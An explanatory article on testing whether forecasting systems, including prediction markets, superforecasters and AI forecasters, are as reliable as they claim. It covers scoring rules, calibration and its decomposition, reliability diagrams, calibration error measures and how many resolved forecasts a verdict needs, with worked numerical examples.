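# Testing whether a forecasting system is as reliable as it claims, and telling its users how far to trust it

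## What does it mean to call a forecasting system reliable?

A forecasting system is any person, crowd, market, statistical model or AI that gives probabilities for events whose outcomes are not yet known. For example, a weather service might give a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and a language model might give a 12% chance of a ceasefire by March. The makers of such systems usually also say how good their forecasts are. When they call a system "reliable", they can mean that its probabilities match how often the events happen, that it does as well as some group of experts, or that a user can safely act on a particular forecast. A system can be reliable in one of these senses but not in another.

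### The kinds of system

Weather services have the longest experience with probabilistic forecasts. They issue probabilities of precipitation and ensemble forecasts, which are made by running a weather model many times with slightly different inputs. WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* lists both as probabilistic forecasts, with their own verification methods.

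Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The name comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts in the 1980s, found them barely better than chance, and later described a small group who did much better. Crowd platforms pool many people's forecasts into one number. The best known, Metaculus, takes participants' track records into account when it combines their forecasts.

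Prediction markets produce forecasts through trading. On Polymarket, a "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. According to Polymarket's documentation, a price of $0.65 should be read as a probability of about 65%. Polymarket and its rival Kalshi handle billions of dollars a month, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026).

An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools and a fixed procedure around it, that gives probabilities for questions stated in words. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, describes a trial of one built by FutureSearch. The system was asked how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, used $8 of credit, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. A competing AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster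 gave 5–10%. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but forecasters who read the same evidence can make the same mistake, and nobody can score the three forecasts before 2040.

### From a question to an outcome

A question resolves when its outcome becomes known and someone can score the forecast. Questions need careful wording to make this possible. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask question writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source, say what happens if that source stops publishing, and set the dates when forecasting opens, when it closes, and when the answer should be known. They also recommend a test from Tetlock, which asks whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the event happened. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" does poorly on this test because countries now seldom declare war. A question about whether the United States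 will lose first place in the IMF's annual GDP rankings before 2050 does much better.

A typical question from a test of AI forecasters asks whether battery-electric cars will make up at least 6.5% of new registrations in Italy in November 2025. It comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), in which Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions and resolve them some months later. About 29% resolved "yes", close to the rate of about 30% at Metaculus. Some questions never resolve properly. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, and Bosse and colleagues put the figure for their set at about 4%.

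Even carefully worded questions can lead to disputes about the outcome. After US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Polymarket ruled that this was not an "invasion", because its contract required an offensive intended to establish control over territory. Quartz reported that traders had staked more than $10.5 million on the invasion contracts, and that some accused the company of redefining words after the fact. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, a $242 million market on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit first resolved "yes", then flipped to "no" after nine days of disputes. A 90% forecast in either market would look very good or very bad depending on the ruling, so a track record partly measures how well a forecaster interprets the rules.

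### Why one outcome settles so little

An event forecast at 70% should fail to happen about three times in ten, so the forecast may have been right even if the event doesn't happen. The statistician Nate Silver had to argue this after the 2016 US election, when his model gave Donald Trump about a 30% chance and Trump won. In remarks that Big Think quotes, Silver called the model a success because others had given Trump no chance at all. A forecast of 50% is also informative. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not "giving up"* (2025) compares it to a bookmaker's even line on two well-matched teams, which is also a best estimate.

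A single event is weak evidence about which of two forecasts was better. Before the 2024 US election, Polymarket gave Trump about a 60% chance of winning and Metaculus about 50%. Trump won, which by Bayes' theorem should multiply the odds in favour of Polymarket's number by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*, a reader who had been 90% sure that Metaculus was nearer the truth should now be 88% sure, and one who had no preference should move only to 55–45 in Polymarket's favour. Even after five straight heads, a coin that was equally likely to be fair or biased 60/40 towards heads still has a 29% chance of being fair.

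A single outcome can be strong evidence about a forecaster when the forecast is extreme. If one forecaster gives an event a 99% chance and another gives it 70%, and the event doesn't happen, the odds shift thirtyfold towards the second forecaster. A forecast of 100% is wrong if the event doesn't happen. For forecasts in the middle of the scale, we need a long run of questions to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

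### Calibration and discrimination

A run of forecasts can be judged on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, call a forecast calibrated if the event happens in 100·*p* percent of the cases given probability *p*. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

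Three imaginary forecasters work in a town where it rains on 60 of 200 days. The base rate of rain, meaning the share of days with rain, is 30%.

The constant forecaster says 30% every day. It is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on 30% of those days, but it tells the townspeople no more than an almanac would. The sharp forecaster says 90% on 50 days, 45 of them wet, and 10% on the other 150, 15 of them wet. It is just as well calibrated, and people can plan around its forecasts. The timid forecaster says 40% on every wet day and 20% on every dry day. It has perfect discrimination but poor calibration. People who take 40% at face value and leave their umbrellas at home get wet every time, but those who have noticed the pattern know to bring one whenever the forecast is 40%.

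Real systems show the same split between calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, though less starkly. On the 1,499 questions of Bosse and colleagues, the small model GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5, but it separated the "yes" cases from the "no" cases less well and had a worse overall score. All five model combinations in that test also gave "yes" too high a probability on average. Their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, while the answer was "yes" for 29% of the questions.

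In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wrote that a good match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies does not by itself show how useful forecasts are. Their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0% or 100%, where forecasts help most.

### Scores, and why honesty pays

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is in. Let *x* be the stated probability, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common rules are

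$$\text{Brier score} = (x-y)^2, \qquad \text{logarithmic score} = -y\log x-(1-y)\log(1-x).$$

Lower is better for both, and a forecaster's score is the mean over all its questions. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) gives the Brier arithmetic for a forecast of 70%: 0.09 if the event happens, 0.49 if it does not. The logarithmic penalties for the same forecast, with natural logarithms, are 0.36 and 1.20. (The formula in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so old scores run from 0 to 2 and come out at double the modern ones.)

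The three rain forecasters score as follows.

| Forecaster | Calibration | Discrimination | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (always 30%) | perfect | none | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Timid (40% or 20%) | poor | perfect | 0.136 | 0.431 |
| Sharp (90% or 10%) | perfect | good | 0.090 | 0.325 |

Each score mixes calibration and discrimination in one number, which makes it handy for ranking and poor for diagnosis.

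Brier's worry was that forecasters would play the system, putting down whatever number the scoring rewarded instead of what they believed. A rule that removes the temptation is called proper: a forecaster expects its best score by stating its true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. Both rules above are strictly proper, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the event has probability *p* and states *x*. The Brier score it expects is

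$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2=(x-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on *x*, and the squared term vanishes only at *x = p*. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is

$$-p\log x-(1-p)\log(1-x),$$

and its slope as *x* varies is $(x-p)/(x(1-x))$. The slope is negative below *p* and positive above it, so the lowest point is again at *x = p*.

Other penalties that look harmless can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *x* and *y*, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

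The two strictly proper rules still differ in how they penalise extreme errors. The worst possible Brier score is 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. In a solar flare forecasting contest that Dimitriadis and colleagues analyse, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite logarithmic score. A forecaster gets an infinite score if even one event occurs to which it assigned probability zero. Whether one such error should outweigh the rest of a forecaster's record is a matter of judgement, and the economist Reinhard Selten thought it should not.

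Publicity tends to use a simpler number, the hit rate, which is the share of questions on which the side given more than 50% won. Jakobson's *Polymarket is Up to 94% Accurate In Predicting Outcomes* reports hit rates of 90% a month before the event and 94% four hours before. A hit rate treats 51% and 99% as the same forecast, so it cannot show calibration. It also depends heavily on the questions and on when the forecasts are made. If 29% of questions resolve "yes", answering "no" to everything is right 71% of the time, and four hours before the end many outcomes are close to settled.

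Brier scores also depend on the questions, so a score means little without a baseline for the same questions. On the set that Bosse and colleagues built, a constant forecast at the base rate would have scored about 0.206, and the best model they tried, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134.

### Three claims that publicity merges

"Our probabilities are calibrated" is a claim about a whole record. Supporting it takes a complete list of forecasts, fixed before the outcomes were known, and a comparison of the stated probabilities with the observed frequencies, usually shown in a reliability diagram. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports such a record for the forecasting company Hypermind, covering 1,141 resolved markets over 12 years, with an average gap of under one percentage point. This is the company's own report, but outsiders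 could check the claim against the data. The title also claims parity with two competitors, which no calibration figure can establish, because even the forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day in the rainy town has a gap of zero.

Supporting the claim "We are as accurate as experts" requires a comparison with named experts, with the same questions put to both sides at the same time, a proper score, and enough questions to rule out luck. Keyrock, a digital-asset firm, says in *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026) that prediction markets "win on every front" against polls, expert panels, intelligence analysts and weather models. Unless the weather models and the markets answered the same questions, a difference between their Brier scores may only mean that one set of questions was easier.

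Karvetski ran a matched test in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, after Polymarket's chief executive had called the platform "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". Karvetski took the 25 recent central bank meetings for which both Polymarket and a panel of superforecasters had given probabilities, and averaged the scores within each meeting. The superforecasters scored 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126, where lower is better. The design is sound, and the result is enough to undermine a claim to be best at everything. However, Karvetski works for Good Judgment, whose superforecasters won. The test is also narrow, because its 1,756 daily forecasts concern only 25 decisions and so carry far less information than the same number of independent forecasts would. The claim that AI forecasters have caught up with superforecasters has a different problem. As Harford notes, the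 humans on the main leaderboard answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are now answering different ones.

The most demanding claim of reliability, "You can rely on this answer," concerns one forecast and one person's decision. An average score over a thousand questions supports that claim only if enough of them resemble the question at hand in subject, wording and horizon (the time between forecast and resolution). Much of the available evidence comes from other kinds of questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one forecasting system, criticizes the leading live benchmarks for including questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings.

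Where a system needs to be reliable also depends on what its user stands to lose. If a missed flood does nine times as much harm as a needless evacuation, it makes sense to evacuate whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 10%. That user would evacuate at either 50% or 90%, so the difference between those forecasts doesn't matter. But a system that gives a 5% chance when floods actually occur 15% of the time is dangerous for that user, however accurate its other forecasts are. The evidence of reliability therefore has to cover forecasts near the probability at which the user's decision changes.

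Sometimes there is no track record to show whether a forecasting system is reliable on a particular kind of question. Astral Codex Ten reports that two AI forecasters put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Its author, who belongs to a movement that is spending money to bring about such a treaty, set the numbers aside, reasoning that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at. That may be right, but someone who disliked the answer would say the same, and there is no record of resolved questions about similar treaties to test the objection against.

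## How is calibration measured from a record of forecasts?

To check whether a system is calibrated, an evaluator groups resolved forecasts with similar probabilities and compares each group's stated probability with the share of its events that happened. Evaluators differ in how they form the groups and how they plot the gaps or summarize them as a number, and these choices can change the conclusion.

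Consider a forecaster who has answered 100 questions, saying 80% to half of them and 20% to the rest.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 20% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

The forecaster is overconfident at both high and low probabilities. With only 50 forecasts, some of the gap could be luck, but for now we can treat the observed frequencies as accurate.

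### Splitting the Brier score

Seventy of these forecasts were on the right side of 50% and scored 0.04 each. The other thirty scored 0.64 each, so the mean Brier score is 0.22. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which reflect the forecaster's miscalibration, the forecaster's discrimination and the uncertainty of the outcomes.

The derivation starts with a single group. Suppose the forecaster gave the probability $P_k$ on $n_k$ occasions, and a share $f_k$ of those events happened. The mean penalty in the group is

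$$f_k(1-P_k)^2+(1-f_k)P_k^2=(P_k-f_k)^2+f_k(1-f_k).$$

This is the same algebra that proves the Brier score proper, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. Now average over all the groups, giving each the weight $n_k/N$, where $N$ is the total number of forecasts. The frequencies $f_k$ average out to the base rate $\bar o$, so the average of $f_k(1-f_k)$ is $\bar o(1-\bar o)$ minus the variance of the $f_k$ around $\bar o$. The whole score is therefore

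$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(P_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

In the example, the forecast in each group differs from the observed frequency by 0.1, so miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01. Both observed frequencies are 0.2 from the base rate of 50%, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22. Murphy called the three parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Meteorologists still use these names, so a low "reliability" is good in their field.

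Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* reaches the same result by scoring three sets of forecasts on the same questions. The original forecasts score 0.22. Replacing every 80% with 70% and every 20% with 30% lowers the score to 0.21. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Miscalibration is the improvement from recalibration (0.22 − 0.21), and discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on the constant one (0.25 − 0.21). The method works for other scores too. With the logarithmic score, the original forecasts score 0.639, which splits into 0.028 (miscalibration) − 0.082 (discrimination) + 0.693 (the constant forecast's score). Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) gives the result for every proper score.

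Even perfect recalibration would leave this forecaster with a score of 0.21. We can't tell why from the record, because different explanations would produce the same table. Each event in the upper group may really have had a 70% chance, or 35 of them may have been bound to happen and 15 bound not to, and someone better informed could have told them apart.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) separates these two sources of error. In its example, half the cases have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance, and a forecaster says 50% for all of them. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, while one who knew each case's chance would score 0.09. Recalibration cannot close the 0.16 gap, because it uses only the forecast, which is the same for every case. The paper also shows that an average of calibrated forecasters is generally not calibrated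 itself, so a maker who has tested each model in an ensemble still has to test the ensemble.

### Reliability diagrams and the choice of bins

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of each group against its stated probability. The example gives two points, (20%, 30%) and (80%, 70%). The line through them is flatter than the diagonal, which is the usual sign of forecasts that are too extreme.

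Many systems can give any probability at all, so that hardly two of their forecasts are the same. The usual remedy is to cut the scale into bins and plot one point per bin. Suppose the 100 forecasts in the example were really a little finer, and someone had rounded them:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 25% | 25 | 10 | 40% |
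| 75% | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 85% | 25 | 15 | 60% |

The diagram now depends on the bins.

| Equal bins | Points on the diagram (stated, observed) | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (50%, 50%) | 0 |
| 2 | (20%, 30%), (80%, 70%) | 0.0100 |
| 10, of which 4 have forecasts | (15%, 20%), (25%, 40%), (75%, 80%), (85%, 60%) | 0.0225 |

The forecaster looks perfectly calibrated with one bin and moderately overconfident with two. With ten bins, it looks slightly too cautious at 75% and badly overconfident at 85%.

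Binning also makes Murphy's three-part sum differ from the Brier score. The exact score of the finer record is 0.2225, but the three parts computed from two bins add up to 0.2200. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe attribute the difference to two further terms, which measure how much the forecasts vary within each bin and how closely that variation tracks the outcomes. They tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether sea surface temperatures in the equatorial Pacific would be above normal. The exact score was 0.19, and with few bins the three-part sum exceeded it by up to 25%.

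Diagrams of real forecasts can be just as unstable. In 2020 Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The three diagrams look drastically different, and the one with 10 bins has a sharp spike near 25% that the data hardly support. Someone who can choose the number of bins after seeing the results can therefore pick the diagram that makes the forecasts look most reliable.

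### CORP: letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan proposed a method, CORP, that leaves the evaluator no such choice. It rests on one assumption, that a higher forecast should never go with a lower chance of the event. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and write each outcome (1 or 0) beside its forecast.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, pool the two and give both their average. If the new average is out of order with its other neighbour, pool again.
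3. Stop when the values no longer fall anywhere. They are the recalibrated probabilities.

Here is a run on eight forecasts.

| Forecast | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pool 20% and 30% | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bring in 40% | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pool 70% and 80% | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
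| Bring in 60% | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

A CORP reliability diagram plots the bottom row against the original forecasts, and each run of equal values serves as a bin. The Brier score is 0.225 for the original forecasts, 0.167 for the recalibrated ones and 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. Miscalibration is the difference between the first two scores, 0.058, and discrimination is the difference between the last two, 0.083. No other set of values that never decreases as the forecast increases would score better on these eight outcomes, under the Brier score or any other proper score. One weakness of the method is that it changes the 90% forecast to 100% because of a single event, so part of the measured miscalibration is noise.

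In the 100-forecast record with two groups, the observed frequencies already rise from 30% to 70%, so CORP pools nothing further and its result matches Murphy's split. In the finer record, the 75% forecasts came true more often than the 85% ones, so CORP merges them at 70%. This gives a miscalibration of 0.0175 and a discrimination of 0.045. If the events this forecaster put at 85% really were less likely than those it put at 75%, the pooled diagram would hide the reversal.

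Dimitriadis and colleagues used the split to compare four kinds of rain forecast for Niamey: the European weather centre's ensemble, a statistically corrected version of it, a forecast based on past rainfall frequencies, and a purely statistical model.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
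| Past frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The European ensemble scored worse than a constant forecast at the base rate would have (0.244). Splitting the score shows that the ensemble told wet days from dry ones better than two of its rivals, but lost this advantage through bad calibration. For instance, when it gave chances of rain between about 40% and 81%, it rained 48% of the time.

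For contests with many entrants, Dimitriadis and colleagues later suggested plotting each forecaster as a point, with miscalibration on one axis and discrimination on the other. Lines across the plot join forecasters with equal scores, so a reader can see which of them reached the same score with different combinations of miscalibration and discrimination.

### Expected calibration error and the integrated calibration index

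Papers on machine learning often report the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average distance between the points of a binned reliability diagram and the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|f_k-\bar p_k\bigr|,$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the average forecast in bin $k$. The example has an ECE of 0.10, meaning that its stated probabilities are off by ten percentage points on average. That is easier to grasp than a squared error of 0.01. However, the ECE ignores the direction of the errors, so a timid forecaster and an overconfident one can have the same value. It also depends on the bins. On the finer record it is 0 with one bin, 0.10 with two and 0.125 with ten.

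In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin, and that noise can produce a positive error even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. They checked such measures in three simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. In one, a language model reads a memo about a scientific paper and estimates the paper's chance of acceptance. For one memo, the true chance is exactly 86%. In two of the three worlds, the usual estimate of calibration error within subgroups was above zero even when they gave it the true probabilities.

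Another version of the ECE uses only the answer to which the system gives the higher probability. It turns a forecast of 20% "yes" into 80% confidence in "no", then compares confidence with the share of correct answers. This can miss a tendency to give "yes" too high a probability, which Bosse and colleagues found in all five of their model combinations. Suppose that, as before, 35 of the 50 events given 80% happen, but only 5 of the 50 given 20% do. Both probabilities are ten points too high, so the ordinary ECE is 0.10. But the system has 80% confidence in all 100 of its answers, and 35 + 45 = 80 of them are right, so this version of the ECE is zero.

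Medical statisticians often avoid bins by drawing a smooth curve through the outcomes. The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average distance between this curve and the diagonal, taken over the forecasts the system made. *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2019) defines it and three related measures: the median distance (E50), the distance that 90% of forecasts stay within (E90), and the largest distance (Emax). In the two-group example, any curve that passes through both points gives an ICI of 0.10, the same as the ECE.

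The average and maximum calibration errors can rank systems in opposite orders. Austin and Steyerberg compared models that predicted death within 30 days of a heart attack, testing them on 6,932 patients. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an ICI of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 of a flexible logistic regression. Yet its largest error was 0.066, against 0.227 for the regression. The maximum can come from a range of predicted risks with very few patients, and the regression's was highly uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.076 to 0.437. The average can hide large errors that are rare. If 1% of a system's forecasts are off by 50 percentage points, they add only 0.005 to its ICI, even though they may be the most important forecasts.

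The supplement to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that smoothing usually adds some noise, so even a perfect model does not get an integrated calibration index (ICI) of exactly zero.

### Calibration slope and intercept

None of these averages says whether the forecasts are too extreme or too cautious. Logistic recalibration does. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. On this scale 50% is 0, 80% is 1.39 and 20% is −1.39. The evaluator fits the line

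$$\log\frac{f}{1-f}=a+b\,\log\frac{x}{1-x},$$

where *x* is the stated probability and *f* is the estimated true frequency. The number *b* is the calibration slope. In the example the observed frequencies of 70% and 30% have log-odds of 0.85 and −0.85, so the slope is 0.847/1.386, or about 0.61. The forecasts stray too far from 50%, and multiplying their log-odds by 0.61 would bring them into line. If the same pattern held further out, a stated 90% would mean about 79% and a stated 99% about 94%.

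A slope above 1 means the forecasts are too cautious. The table in the supplement to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* gives this rule backwards.

The calibration intercept shows whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues estimate it in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* by fixing the slope at 1 and fitting *a* alone. A positive value means that the forecasts are too low on average. In the main example it is zero, because both the forecasts and the outcomes average 50%. For the forecaster who leans towards "yes", with 35 and 5 events in the two groups, it is about −0.62, which amounts to cutting the odds of every forecast nearly in half.

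A system can have a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 and still be wrong at particular probabilities. For example, suppose it makes 50 forecasts each at 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, and the events happen 7, 10, 40 and 43 times respectively. The intercept is 0 and the slope is within 0.01 of 1, but events given 70% happen 80% of the time. Van Calster and colleagues therefore call a correct slope and intercept only "weak" calibration. They use "moderate" for calibration in the ordinary sense and "strong" for risks that are right for every combination of patient characteristics, which they regard as utopian. They also note that standard fitting methods guarantee a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 on the data used to build a model, so these values are not evidence of calibration when a maker calculates them from the same questions it used to adjust its system.

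### Who pays for miscalibration

Van Calster and colleagues prove that acting on moderately calibrated forecasts is never worse, on average, than ignoring them and treating every case alike. Acting on miscalibrated forecasts can be worse, as the main example shows.

Suppose a user loses three units by missing an event and one by acting on a false alarm. Acting then has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of the event exceeds 25%. A user who trusts the stated probabilities acts on the 80% forecasts and ignores the 20% ones. This produces 15 false alarms and 15 misses, for a total loss of 15 + 45 = 60. Always acting would have reduced the loss to 50, because the events given a 20% chance happened 30% of the time, which is above the user's threshold. The miscalibration would not have harmed a user with a threshold of 50%.

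Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend showing this with a Murphy curve, which plots a forecaster's average loss at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the Brier score. In the example, recalibration lowers the curve only between 20% and 30% and between 70% and 80%, so users with other thresholds gain nothing from recalibration. The area under the curve falls by 0.01, which is exactly the miscalibration.

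### Forecasts of quantities

A forecaster can predict a number, such as next year's inflation rate, with a range or a full probability distribution. The simplest check is interval coverage. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals, about 80% of the outcomes should fall inside them.

A forecaster can achieve 80% coverage without skill by making eight of every ten intervals too wide to be informative and the other two too narrow to contain the outcome. Coverage also uses little of the information in a full distribution. The probability integral transform, or PIT, uses more. For each forecast, it is the probability that the forecaster gave to values at or below the actual outcome. Suppose a forecaster expects inflation of 3%, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and inflation turns out to be 3.6%. The outcome is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the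 PIT value is 0.88. The central 80% interval runs from PIT 0.1 to PIT 0.9, so this outcome falls just inside.

If the forecasts are calibrated, PIT values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Imagine ten inflation forecasts with the values

0.01, 0.03, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30, 0.55, 0.72, 0.93, 0.97, 0.99.

An even spread would put two values in each fifth of the scale. Here the counts are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 3. Too many outcomes lie in the tails, so the distributions are too narrow. The 80% intervals contained only four of the ten outcomes, and the 50% intervals contained three. Values clustered in the middle would have meant that the distributions were too wide, and values clustered near 1 would have meant that the forecasts were too low.

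Weather services make the same check on an ensemble by counting how many of its members fall below each outcome and plotting the results as a rank histogram. Siegert warns that an unreliable ensemble can produce a flat histogram. Suppose winter temperatures always fall in the lower half of the forecast distribution and summer temperatures in the upper half, spread evenly across each half. The forecasts are too warm in winter and too cold in summer, but the combined histogram is flat. The 80% intervals also have correct coverage in each season.

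A bank regulator who checks only calibration can accept a worse forecasting method and reject a better one. Banks forecast a "value at risk", a loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days, and regulators count how often they exceed it. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) compared three methods on 14 years of prices for S&P 500 futures. The crudest method, which takes the 1% level from the past 250 trading days, is the slowest to react to a crisis. It had the worst score, 5.11 against 4.02 for the best, but it was the only one to pass the paper's calibration test. The method with the best score was the most informative and the worst calibrated.

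### Unsettled questions about the measures

Statisticians agree on what the three parts of a score should mean but not on how to estimate them, because the estimates depend on how one recalibrates the forecasts. Siegert illustrates this with 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before. He estimated miscalibration at 0.022 with five bins and at 0.010 with a logistic curve fitted by minimising the Brier score. When he fitted the same curve by maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method, recalibration improved the score by only about 0.001.

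Dimitriadis, who helped create CORP, and Puke now argue for a simpler method, which fits a straight line to outcomes against forecasts. CORP can fit noise, especially when forecasts are already close to calibrated, and this makes it hard to attach valid margins of error to its results. A line has only two parameters, and the calibration curve for perfectly calibrated forecasts is itself a straight line. On the finer 100-forecast record, the line gives a miscalibration of 0.011, compared with CORP's 0.0175. A line can miss a real bend, but Dimitriadis and Puke respond that an evaluator can add curved terms, and that they found no evidence of bends in their own data. Both CORP and the line guarantee that miscalibration and discrimination are never negative, whereas kernel smoothing and logistic curves do not.

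*Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses CORP only to describe where a difference in scores comes from, and bases its verdict on the Brier score for fresh data. Any split computed from a finite record tends to overstate how much recalibration could achieve, as *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows for the standard version.

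There has also been no accepted way to judge how large a component must be to matter. Dimitriadis and Puke partly address this with a test of whether two forecasters differ in calibration or in discrimination. They applied it to forecasts of American inflation by professionals and ordinary consumers. The two groups' overall scores usually did not differ significantly. Comparing the components separately showed that the groups were similarly calibrated, but the professionals discriminated significantly better.

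Discrimination also depends on the reference forecast. Siegert scored forecasts of European summer temperature with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities by adding it up over every possible threshold. The forecasts had a discrimination of 0.079°C when the reference was the long-run distribution of temperatures, and 0.043°C when it was a simple forecast based on the previous summer. Their miscalibration was the same in both cases. A system's maker can therefore make it look more informative by choosing a weak reference forecast.

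Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty all change with the base rate, so comparing them across sets of questions can mislead. The main forecaster says 80% for 70% of the events that happen and for 30% of those that do not. Suppose it keeps doing so on a new set of 100 questions, of which only 20 resolve "yes". It then says 80% for 14 events and 24 non-events, so its 80% forecasts come true only 37% of the time. Miscalibration rises from 0.01 to 0.077, although the forecaster separates events from non-events exactly as before and its Brier score is still 0.22. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove that a measure of the Brier type is unaffected by such shifts only if it depends solely on the mean squared error on events and the mean squared error on non-events. In this example both are 0.22 on both sets of questions.

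## How many resolved forecasts does a verdict need?

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's record will usually differ somewhat from its stated probabilities, because outcomes vary by chance. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 events an 80% chance and 14 of them (70%) happen. A calibrated forecaster would see 14 or fewer about one time in five, so the record is compatible with perfect calibration. If 280 of 400 such events happen, the frequency is again 70%, but a calibrated forecaster would get a result that low less than once in 100,000 tries.

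Luck can also hide miscalibration. If the events that a forecaster puts at 80% happen only 70% of the time, there is a 24% chance that at least 16 of the next 20 will happen, in which case the record will show no overconfidence.

The standard error measures how far chance typically moves an observed frequency from the forecast probability. For *n* independent forecasts of probability *p*, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 80% forecasts, that is 8.9 percentage points with 20 forecasts and 2 points with 400. In the earlier example of 100 forecasts, 35 of the 50 events given 80% happened, and a calibrated forecaster would see 35 or fewer about 6% of the time. The 20% forecasts were also overconfident. Across both groups, 70 of the 100 forecasts were on the right side of 50%. A calibrated forecaster would average 80, and would get 70 or fewer only about 1% of the time.

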